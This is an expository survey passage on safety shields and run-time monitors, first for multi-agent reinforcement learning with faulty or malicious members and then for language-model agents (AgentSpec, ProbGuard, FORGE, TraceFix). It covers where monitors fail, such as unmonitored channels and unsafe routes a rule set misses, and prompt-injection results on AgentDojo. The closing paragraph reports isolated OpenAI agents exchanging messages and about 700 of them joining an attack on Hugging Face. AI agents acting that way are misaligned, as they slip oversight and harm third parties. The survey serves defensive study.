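The absence of collisions is less impressive given that, with three agents that see one cell ahead, the shield ran out of safe actions in 41% of the runs. A real robot would still have to do something at that point. The simple shield never failed in these tests, but at most 6% of the teams using it reached their targets. A certified contract cannot run out of safe actions, because certification requires every list to contain an action throughout the winning region. The tests also count a collision only when two agents are in the same cell, so agents may swap places, which the corridor's specification forbids.

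In a smaller test, two agents that could see one cell ahead learnt by Q-learning on a 3×3 grid. No shield failed there, and the shielded agents never collided. The agents reached their targets most often with the branching shield, whether they had trained with it or received it only afterwards.

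## Teams with faulty or malicious members

All the team shields described so far depend on every member behaving as designed. A central shield needs the robots to report their positions correctly and carry out its corrections, while local shields need every agent to stay within its list of allowed actions. A broken motor, a software error or an intruder can make either kind fail. If the designer knows which member may fail, verification can treat that member as an opponent and sometimes still prove that the others are safe, but the team may have to give up its best action or its whole task.

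### Four kinds of failure

In the mildest failure, a member stops or errs at random. This breaks the assumption that a robot performs the action its shield approved. Suppose the two robots in the corridor stand next to each other, away from the walls, with blue on the left. The pair (left, left) is safe only if blue moves, because otherwise orange drives into it, and (right, right) is safe only if orange moves. The other four safe pairs remain safe if either or both robots stall. These same four pairs remain after splitting the central shield into local ones, so in this state the local shields prevent a collision during a stall without blocking any more pairs. In Level-Based Foraging, however, if one agent stalls while the other lifts, the attempt fails, which violates the specification.

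Random errors are harder to tolerate than stalls. Suppose orange performs a random action once in 100 steps, and a third of these errors are "left". If the robots stand side by side for 100 steps, the chance of a collision is about 28%. If there is one empty cell between them and orange moves back after each error, a collision requires two "left" errors in a row, and the chance over 100 steps falls to about 0.1%.

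A member can also fail by ignoring its shield. The soundness theorem for contract shields, from Adalat and colleagues, holds only if every joint action lies within all the agents' lists. One agent that acts outside its list can void the guarantee for the whole team. The shields are also defined only inside the winning region, so if the breach takes the team out of that region, even the non-faulty agents have no list to follow.

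Ordered promises limit the damage better. In the line of cars, each car relies only on the cars behind it. If the fifth car from the back ignores its shield, it can hit the sixth, which may then be unable to keep its distance from the seventh. The four cars at the back keep their guarantees if the faulty car's speed still changes only in ways the model allows, which may not be the case if it stops instantly in a crash.

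Members can also send false observations or messages, which breaks the assumption that the state the shield uses matches the real one. Suppose blue is in cell 3 and orange is in cell 4 but reports cell 5. The central shield calculates that one empty cell separates them and lets blue move right while orange stays. They collide, although both robots obeyed the shield. Local shields have the same weakness, because an agent with a false observation applies the list for a different state.

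The last failure is a compromised shield, which breaks the assumption that the running program is the one the designer verified. A central shield that replaces actions can override every robot, so an intruder who controls it controls the team. A compromised local shield directly affects only one agent, which looks to the rest of the team like a member that ignores its shield. Shields that only list permitted actions are less dangerous when compromised, because the agent can still choose a safe action when the list includes unsafe ones, though the *Snake* experiments showed that it may not have learnt to do so.

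### The price of tolerating a broken promise

In the two-agent example, agent 1's shield permits both numbers because agent 2 has promised to pick 0. If agent 2 breaks its promise and both agents pick 1, they produce the unsafe pair, even though agent 1 followed its shield and the shield worked as designed.

To tolerate this failure, agent 1's shield must permit only 0. The team is then safe whatever agent 2 does, but it can never play its best pair, (1, 0). Suppose (1, 0) earns 10 points per round and (0, 0) earns 6, and agent 2 breaks its promise once in 1,000 rounds. Trusting agent 2 gains about 4,000 points between violations. That gain may justify the risk if a violation causes only minor damage, such as a dented bumper, but a specification of what must never happen does not allow any violations in exchange for points.

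Some tasks can't be completed unless agents trust their teammates. In Pressure Plate, for example, the runner can't reach the goal unless it trusts the agents holding the doors.

### Treating a suspect as an opponent

A safety game already has an environment that makes the worst possible moves. If the designer suspects a particular member, its actions can move to the environment's side. Let $h$ be the healthy members' joint action and $f$ the suspect's action. The computation starts with all states that don't violate the specification and repeats

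$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \exists h \;\forall f,\ \mathrm{Post}(s,(h,f)) \subseteq W_k \,\}$$

where $\mathrm{Post}$ contains every state that could follow. Without a suspect, the team would only need to find one safe combination of $h$ and $f$. Now $h$ must be safe in combination with every possible $f$.

In the corridor, this computation removes every state. Suppose blue is in cell 3, orange is in cell 4, and orange keeps driving left. Blue can retreat to cell 2, then cell 1, but on the third step orange drives into it at the wall. Blue can't get past, because swapping places counts as a collision. A hostile orange robot can do this from any starting position, so no shield on blue alone can guarantee blue's safety. With two cooperative robots, the same corridor had no unrecoverable states. The designer would have to change the corridor, for example by adding a side bay, or install a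 switch that cuts the suspect robot's power.

The method works better when the healthy members have room to react or the suspect's abilities are limited. In the line of cars, for example, the front car moves at random and counts as part of the environment. The car behind it keeps a safe distance whatever the front car does within its limits on speed and acceleration. The shield against an adversary in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* uses the same worst-case calculation.

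The specification may also need to change. If two members are malicious, the others cannot stop them from colliding with each other. A rule against all collisions is then unenforceable, and the designer can at best protect the healthy members.

### Coalitions in stochastic games

The worst-case approach also works with probabilities. Parker describes model checking for stochastic games, which include Markov games and games in which the players take turns. A logic called rPATL can express what a coalition of players can achieve if all the others work against it. For a team of three in which the green robot is the suspect, a designer could ask for

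$$\langle\langle blue, orange \rangle\rangle\, P_{\min=?}(\Diamond\, collision)$$

This is the lowest collision probability that blue and orange can guarantee together while green tries to maximize it.

If the players take turns, the calculation works backwards from the collisions, as in ordinary model checking. It uses the lowest risk among the available actions in states where a coalition member moves, and the highest in states where the suspect moves.

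Robots that move at the same time are harder to analyse. Suppose blue and a hostile robot each choose between a narrow and a wide corridor without seeing the other's choice. The table shows the probability of a collision.

| | Hostile robot takes narrow | Hostile robot takes wide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue takes narrow | 1 | 0 |
| Blue takes wide | 0 | 0.5 |

Blue's best strategy is to choose at random, taking the narrow corridor with probability 1/3 and the wide one with probability 2/3. The risk is then 1/3 whichever corridor the hostile robot takes. A model in which the robots take turns gives the wrong answer. The calculated risk is 0.5 if blue moves first, because the hostile robot can follow it into the wide corridor, and 0 if blue moves second. Parker reports that examples from robotics, computer security and communication protocols also show the shortcomings of turn-based models.

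A shield with an absolute guarantee can't approve either corridor at this junction, since neither is sure to be safe. A shield that lists permitted actions can't enforce the best mixture. It would have to control the probabilities with which blue chooses each corridor, and the hostile robot must not be able to predict the choice.

When agents move simultaneously, the model checker has to solve a small optimisation problem like this one for every state in each round of the calculation. Parker notes that compact ways of storing large models have helped with turn-based games, but that it is unclear how to adapt them to simultaneous ones.

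A suspect may also be selfish without being hostile. In one of Parker's examples, model checking of an energy management protocol revealed weaknesses that appear when some participants behave selfishly, and a simple incentive scheme reduced the problem. The tools can analyze such cases by computing equilibria, in which no player gains by changing its strategy alone. Equilibrium analysis is less pessimistic than treating the selfish member as an enemy, but its result holds only if the designer is right about what that member wants.

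### When the culprit could be anyone

All of this assumes that the designer knows which agents might be faulty. If any two of ten agents may be faulty, there are 45 possible pairs. A healthy agent can rule out the nine pairs that include itself, but its action has to be safe whichever of the remaining 36 is the faulty pair.

Sometimes no such action exists, even though each case has a solution on its own. Suppose blue is in cell 3 of the corridor, between orange in cell 2 and green in cell 4, and one of the two neighbours is hostile. If blue and green knew that orange was hostile, both could move right and be safe for the next step. If blue and orange knew that green was hostile, both could move left. But blue doesn't know which neighbour is hostile. Orange could block a move to the left if it is hostile, and green could block a move to the right. If blue stays, the hostile robot can drive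 into it.

The computation also grows. A central shield that covers every pair would need to find a joint action that stays safe when any two agents replace their parts of it. With ten agents and five actions each, every proposal can result in 761 joint actions, counting the proposal itself, 40 with one agent's action changed, and 720 with two changed. The shield would have to check all of them for each proposal it considers, in a game that is already far too large at this team size.

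Monitoring the agents helps only after a breach. If everyone's actions are visible and healthy agents never leave their lists of allowed actions, the first breach identifies one culprit and reduces the 45 possible pairs of culprits to nine. Good behaviour doesn't rule out any pair, because a malicious agent can obey its shield until a breach would do the most damage. The team must therefore keep all its precautions against two culprits until the first breach. If agents can also send false reports, even an apparent breach may not be real.

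When the other members can't identify which member is faulty or malicious, the problem becomes a game with incomplete information. Parker notes that much less work has been done on verifying partially observable games than on the single-agent version. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published team shield with a proof that covers unidentified faulty or malicious members.

### Shields on only some of the agents

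Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested teams in which some agents have no shield. Their shields don't block actions but make risky ones less likely. The designer writes the rules as a program in the language ProbLog, which gives the probability that each action is safe. The shield then replaces the agent's policy $\pi$ with

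$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)}{P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s)}\; \pi(a \mid s)$$

where the denominator is the average safety of the original policy. Suppose an agent picks action A with probability 0.8 and action B with probability 0.2, and A is safe half the time while B is always safe. The average safety is 0.6. The shield lowers the probability of A to about 0.67, which raises the average safety to about 0.67. The agent still picks A most of the time. An action disappears completely only if the program gives it no chance of being safe.

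Chatterji and Acar prove that a shielded team is at least as safe as the same team without shields, but only in expectation. They state that the method doesn't guarantee safety at every step, unlike the factored shields for separate regions. They also define safety broadly as compliance with the designer's rules, and most of their rules concern cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, for example, two players earn 5 points each if both hunt a stag and 2 each if both hunt a hare. Players without shields hunted hares, while players with a shield that ruled out hares always earned 5.

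Chatterji and Acar tested partial shielding in a game with five players, each of whom can keep a coin or put it into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by a factor that varies from round to round and divides it equally. If the factor is 2.5, each contributed coin earns the group 2.5 but returns only 0.5 to its giver, so every player has an incentive to keep its coin. Between zero and five of the players had shields, which forced them to contribute. When the average factor was between 1 and 5, cooperation and rewards rose with the number of shields. When it was 0.5, contributed coins lost value on average, so the shields lowered the group's average reward.

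The effect was stronger when the players shared neural network parameters, because what the shielded players learnt then also changed the unshielded ones. In a second game, where five agents hunt stags together on a grid, two shields were enough for a team with fully shared networks to hunt noticeably more stags than teams that shared less.

These results provide little evidence about teams with faulty robots. The unshielded agents were learning normally and pursuing their own rewards, and in the most successful teams they shared their networks with shielded agents, which an intruder wouldn't do. The grid experiments also show a risk of relying on others, because an agent that heads for a stag is penalized if its partner doesn't come. Teams of two agents averaged 5.5 failed attempts per episode to hunt a stag alone when neither had a shield and 11 when both had the stricter of two shields,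 although the shielded agents' rewards were many times higher.

### Models that follow a changing situation

A shield can also respond to failures by updating its model while the team is running. *Runtime Verification-Based Safe MARL for Optimized Safety Policy Generation for Multi-Robot Systems* (Liu and Li, 2024) applies this idea to warehouse robots, where the main dangers are collisions, conflicts and congestion. The system builds a Markov game at run time and checks it with PRISM-games, a model checker for stochastic games. If the check fails, PRISM-games returns a counterexample, a sequence of states and actions that breaks a requirement. The system uses the counterexample to divide states more finely or remove unsafe ones, and repeats the check until the requirements hold or no further refinement is possible. The robots then train with a limit on their expected safety cost.

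Liu and Li report that two robots can reach their target with probability 1. But the query puts both robots in the same coalition, so it treats neither as an opponent. To find out what happens if robot 2 turns hostile, the designer would have to leave it out of the coalition. Liu and Li's safety query also returned a probability of 1, but it tests whether the robots eventually reach a state labelled "safe". Taken literally, the query would allow the robots to collide before reaching such a state. Ruling out collisions requires a query that covers every state along the way.

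Riley's adaptive version of assured reinforcement learning also computes new plans at run time, but it handles changes in the building, such as blocked passages, and treats the number of robots as fixed. If one of two patrol robots broke down, the other could stay within its risk limit, but the broken robot's rooms would go unvisited until a designer supplied a model for a smaller team. If a faulty robot reported a dangerous passage as harmless, the model checker would verify the next plan against a false map.

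Some recent methods respond to failures by changing the agent's goals or plans. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repairs specifications in which the system's obligations depend on assumptions about its environment. In *Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields*, Ferrando and Cardoso present a shield for agents that choose plans based on explicit beliefs and goals. They note that earlier methods mostly cover single agents and reject unsafe actions immediately, whereas their shield can also respond to changes caused by other agents.

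### Training a team to expect failures

Robust multi-agent learning exposes the team to failures during training and then measures how well the team copes, rather than trying to prove that a failure is harmless. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) studies Byzantine failures, in which a member may do anything and the others don't know which member has failed. It assumes at most one adversary, which stays the same throughout an episode.

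Li and colleagues give each agent a neural network that uses the agent's past observations and actions to estimate who the adversary is. Earlier methods instead trained agents to do well on average over all the possible adversaries. Suppose one of four agents is an adversary, and at first each is equally likely. If one of them does something that an adversary would do 90% of the time and a healthy agent 10% of the time, the probability that it is the adversary rises from 25% to 75%. The others can then rely on it less and continue to cooperate among themselves. A shield with an absolute guarantee would still have to allow for the 25% chance that the adversary is one of the other three.

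The researchers tested the method in a simple matrix game, in Level-Based Foraging and in a *StarCraft II* battle of four soldiers against three. They trained five teams for each environment and attacked each member of each team in turn. In the hardest test, the attacker learnt a policy to harm that particular team as much as possible. In the other tests, a member acted at random, received distorted observations or followed a policy trained against a different team. Averaged over these conditions, the method earned 5.81% more reward than the alternatives in the matrix game, 5.88% more in foraging and 25.45% more in *StarCraft II*. Against the hardest attacks, it did as well as a version given the adversary's identity.

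The *StarCraft II* tests also show how a malicious member can do harm just by appearing to help. In a team trained with one of the earlier methods, the malicious member moved forward, and two soldiers at half health retreated as if an ally were coming to cover them. This left a weaker soldier exposed, and the enemy eliminated it.

Li and colleagues found that their agents also coped with distorted observations, which were absent from training. The researchers explain that a false observation harms the team by changing the action of the agent that receives it, so its teammates see the same thing as with any other wrong action. This reasoning doesn't extend to false messages, which can mislead several healthy agents at once.

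The theory behind the method shows that, as time goes to infinity, agents that learn who the adversary is earn at least as much reward against the worst adversary as agents that only average over who it might be. It doesn't guarantee that the team will avoid any particular state, so an adversary could cause a collision long before the others identify it. The tests used the most harmful attackers that training could find, but worse ones may exist.

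*Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces MARTA, a more recent and more selective method that concentrates failures in the states where they affect performance most. It adds two artificial players to the team's training. The Switcher decides when a failure happens and which agent fails, and the Adversary then controls that agent, either at random or in the most harmful way. Mguni and colleagues argue that methods which assume random or constant failures can make a team too cautious and inefficient. MARTA can be added to standard learning algorithms, but like the method of Li and colleagues, it produces policies rather than a component that blocks unsafe actions.

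A natural addition to such training would be a shield that treats a member as an opponent once the team has identified it as faulty or malicious, but the team must identify the right member. In *Interpretable Failure Analysis In Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shefin, Gupta and Le (2026) look for the agent where a failure began and trace how it spread through the team. They also aim to explain why a detector may flag a healthy agent first, when the attacked agent's behaviour has disturbed its teammates. A shield that acted on the first alarm could treat the healthy agent as an opponent and continue to trust the attacked one.

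## Run-time checks on agents built from language models

A language-model agent uses a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, to choose its actions. It acts through software tools, for example by running code, sending an email or querying a database. The result of each action is added to the text the model uses to choose the next one. Nobody can list the system's possible states in advance, because a state would include every file, every message and everything the agent has read.

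It is also hard to define which states are unsafe. It is clear when a cart has gone over the edge, but deleting a file may be what the user wants. Two systems from 2025 handle this differently. AgentSpec enforces written rules about actions and events. Pro2Guard, which its developers have since renamed ProbGuard, describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts and learns from recorded runs how likely the agent is to stay safe.

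### Rules with a trigger, a condition and a response

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for safety rules. In one rule for a simulated household robot, the trigger is "pour", the condition is that the target is not on a list of objects that are allowed to get wet, and the response is to stop.

Suppose a user tells the robot to pour a mug of water onto a laptop. The language model plans to find the mug, fill it, pick it up, find the laptop and pour. The first four actions don't trigger the rule. Before the fifth, AgentSpec checks the list, doesn't find the laptop on it and ends the run. Houseplants are on the list, so the robot could pour water onto one. Instead of stopping, a rule can also ask the user for permission, make the language model reconsider or carry out a prescribed action.

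This rule can trigger at the last moment because the robot can always refrain from pouring. A rule that triggered only when a cart reached the edge would trigger too late. The user can write a rule that triggers earlier, but has to work out the safety margin, which the 2017 shield computed by solving a game.

Without AgentSpec, the household robot completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With it, the robot completed none, while its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. AgentSpec also prevented violations in all eight tests with Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model.

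In the third test, a code-writing agent received 750 risky instructions. Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec caught over 90% of the risky programs. Their table shows that the agent tried to run code in 422 cases and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The figure rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run.

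Checking a rule's conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a whole run. If the rule asks for permission, the delay depends on how quickly the user answers.

The researchers wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the tests. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 language model caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving tests. One of o1's household rules banned all pouring, even for watering plants. For the household robot, the paper gives 95.56% both as the share of alarms that were justified and as the share of risky tasks stopped. The second description contradicts the reported recall of 70.96%, since recall is the share of risky tasks that the rules catch.

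### Predicting danger from recorded runs

In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) address dangers that build up over several steps. In their main example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An intervention works like this:

1. The designer chooses the facts that matter: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. These give at most eight abstract states.
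2. The agent performs the task many times. A program translates each run into a sequence of abstract states and counts the transitions. In the example, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of the 184 transitions from the state with the stove off and the agent in the kitchen, which gives a probability of about 0.17.
3. The model checker PRISM calculates the probability of never reaching the unsafe state from each of the others.
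4. During a new run, the agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The calculated probability of staying safe is 0.86, which is below the required 0.9.
5. The program adds a warning to the text that the language model reads. It contains the rule, the current state and the evidence for the prediction. The model can then change its plan, for example by turning off the stove before leaving.

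A warning is weaker than a shield because the language model can ignore it, but ProbGuard can also halt the run. Both responses rely on a prediction of what the agent usually does, not the safest thing it could do. If a new language model behaves differently, the designer has to record new runs.

The program also has to allow for transitions that could happen but are missing from the recordings. It estimates the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ as

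$$\frac{n_{ij}+1}{n_i+k_i}$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of recorded moves from $i$ to $j$, $n_i$ the number of all recorded moves from $i$, and $k_i$ the number of moves from $i$ that the designer considers possible. Suppose two moves are possible and the agent has made the same one all ten times. The other still gets a probability of 1/12, or about 0.08. If it leads to the unsafe state, a move that nobody has ever observed uses up most of the permitted risk of 0.1.

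The household tests used the language model GPT-4o-mini and 30 recorded runs per task. The threshold in the table is the lowest acceptable probability of staying safe, so a higher value is stricter.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
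| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest halting rule prevented most of the unsafe runs, but under it about 87% of runs ended with neither a violation nor a completed task. Warnings kept the agent far more useful, but about one run in seven was still unsafe.

ProbGuard's developers also tested it on Apollo. With a threshold of 0.3, it gave no false alarms and predicted the violation in all seven scenarios. However, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. One came 0.01 seconds before, which is less than the roughly 0.1 seconds the check takes. The earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before the violation, but it required a threshold of 0.7, at which the false-alarm rate in safe runs was 100%.

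For the household agent, calculating the probability takes 430 milliseconds per decision on average. With up to 32 abstract states, storing the values for all of them in advance reduces the delay to less than 50 milliseconds.

### Which parts are verified

AgentSpec's rules have a precise meaning, but nobody has proved that following them keeps the agent safe. The rules' conditions are Python functions written by a person or a language model. One rule is meant to stop programs from spreading content from untrusted websites. It looks for suspicious commands in the code but doesn't trace where the data goes, so it can misjudge a program.

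ProbGuard uses PRISM to calculate risk exactly for its learned model, but that model depends on a hand-written abstraction and probabilities estimated from data. To ensure an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the developers' formula requires between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs per household task, far more than the 30 they used. More runs wouldn't fix a poor abstraction. If the abstraction doesn't record whether a pot contains water or oil, ProbGuard assigns both the same risk.

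*Tether* (2026) proves more about the rules themselves. A language model writes a proof by induction that a policy keeps secret data away from an agent in runs of any length, and the proof checker Lean verifies it. The guarantee still depends on someone having marked the right data as secret.

Turning ordinary language into formal requirements is another obstacle. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and call this step the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

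### Safe steps that add up to a violation

Blocking unsafe actions doesn't ensure that the agent finishes its task safely. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, a run-time check blocked 94% of the unsafe actions of agents that handle transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This result needs replication. A shield computed from a full model would block those routes too, but a set of rules covers only the routes its author thought of.

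Some violations can be detected only by comparing runs. Suppose a loan decision must not depend on the applicant's religion. Either decision might be legitimate on its own, so an observer would have to compare two runs that differ only in religion. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) proves a similar limit for rules about what an agent may use data for. A monitor that checks each action separately must either miss all violations that appear only in such comparisons or sometimes raise false alarms.

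### Checking several agents together

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that tracks influence from one agent to another. It records each message, tool call and result, along with the earlier events that may have influenced it. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if its content may depend on both an untrusted document and secret data. If one agent reads a secret file and passes a summary to a second, FORGE treats the second agent's email as depending on the secret.

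FORGE builds its record while the agents run, so it doesn't need a list of states. But because it checks only the action an agent is about to take, it can't detect whether the agents are heading for a situation in which every useful action breaks a rule.

In one test, five agents needed a supervisor's approval to query a database of drug labels. Without FORGE, they made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. With FORGE, they made none and still reached the correct answer in every trial, but the average run time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether hidden instructions can mislead a single agent, FORGE reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. However, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%.

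FORGE's guarantee holds only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and has an accurate record of what influenced it. Palumbo and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't cover channels the monitor isn't connected to.

Another approach verifies how the agents coordinate before they start. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to design a protocol that specifies which agents may send each other messages and when they may use shared resources. A model checker then examines every possible order of events, within set limits on the message queues. In a task with seven agents, it found that one agent could finish while another was still revising its work, leaving others waiting forever. After two repairs, the checker found no violations in 7.7 million states.

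The model's states can be listed because it leaves out the content of the agents' work and keeps only each agent's position in the protocol, the waiting messages and the resources in use. The proof therefore covers coordination but not whether the agents' work is correct or harmless.

The proof also assumes that the agents follow the protocol. At run time, a monitor rejects messages on undeclared channels but doesn't enforce the order of the steps, which the agents receive only as written instructions. With verified protocols, 14.1% of runs got stuck, compared with 31.1% with unverified ones. Xia and colleagues suggest tracking each agent's position in the protocol so that the monitor can also enforce the order.

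All of this requires the designer to know how the agents can influence each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separate shields designed for the planned isolation would not have accounted for agents influencing each other, and a team shield would have needed a model of communication that the designers hadn't planned.
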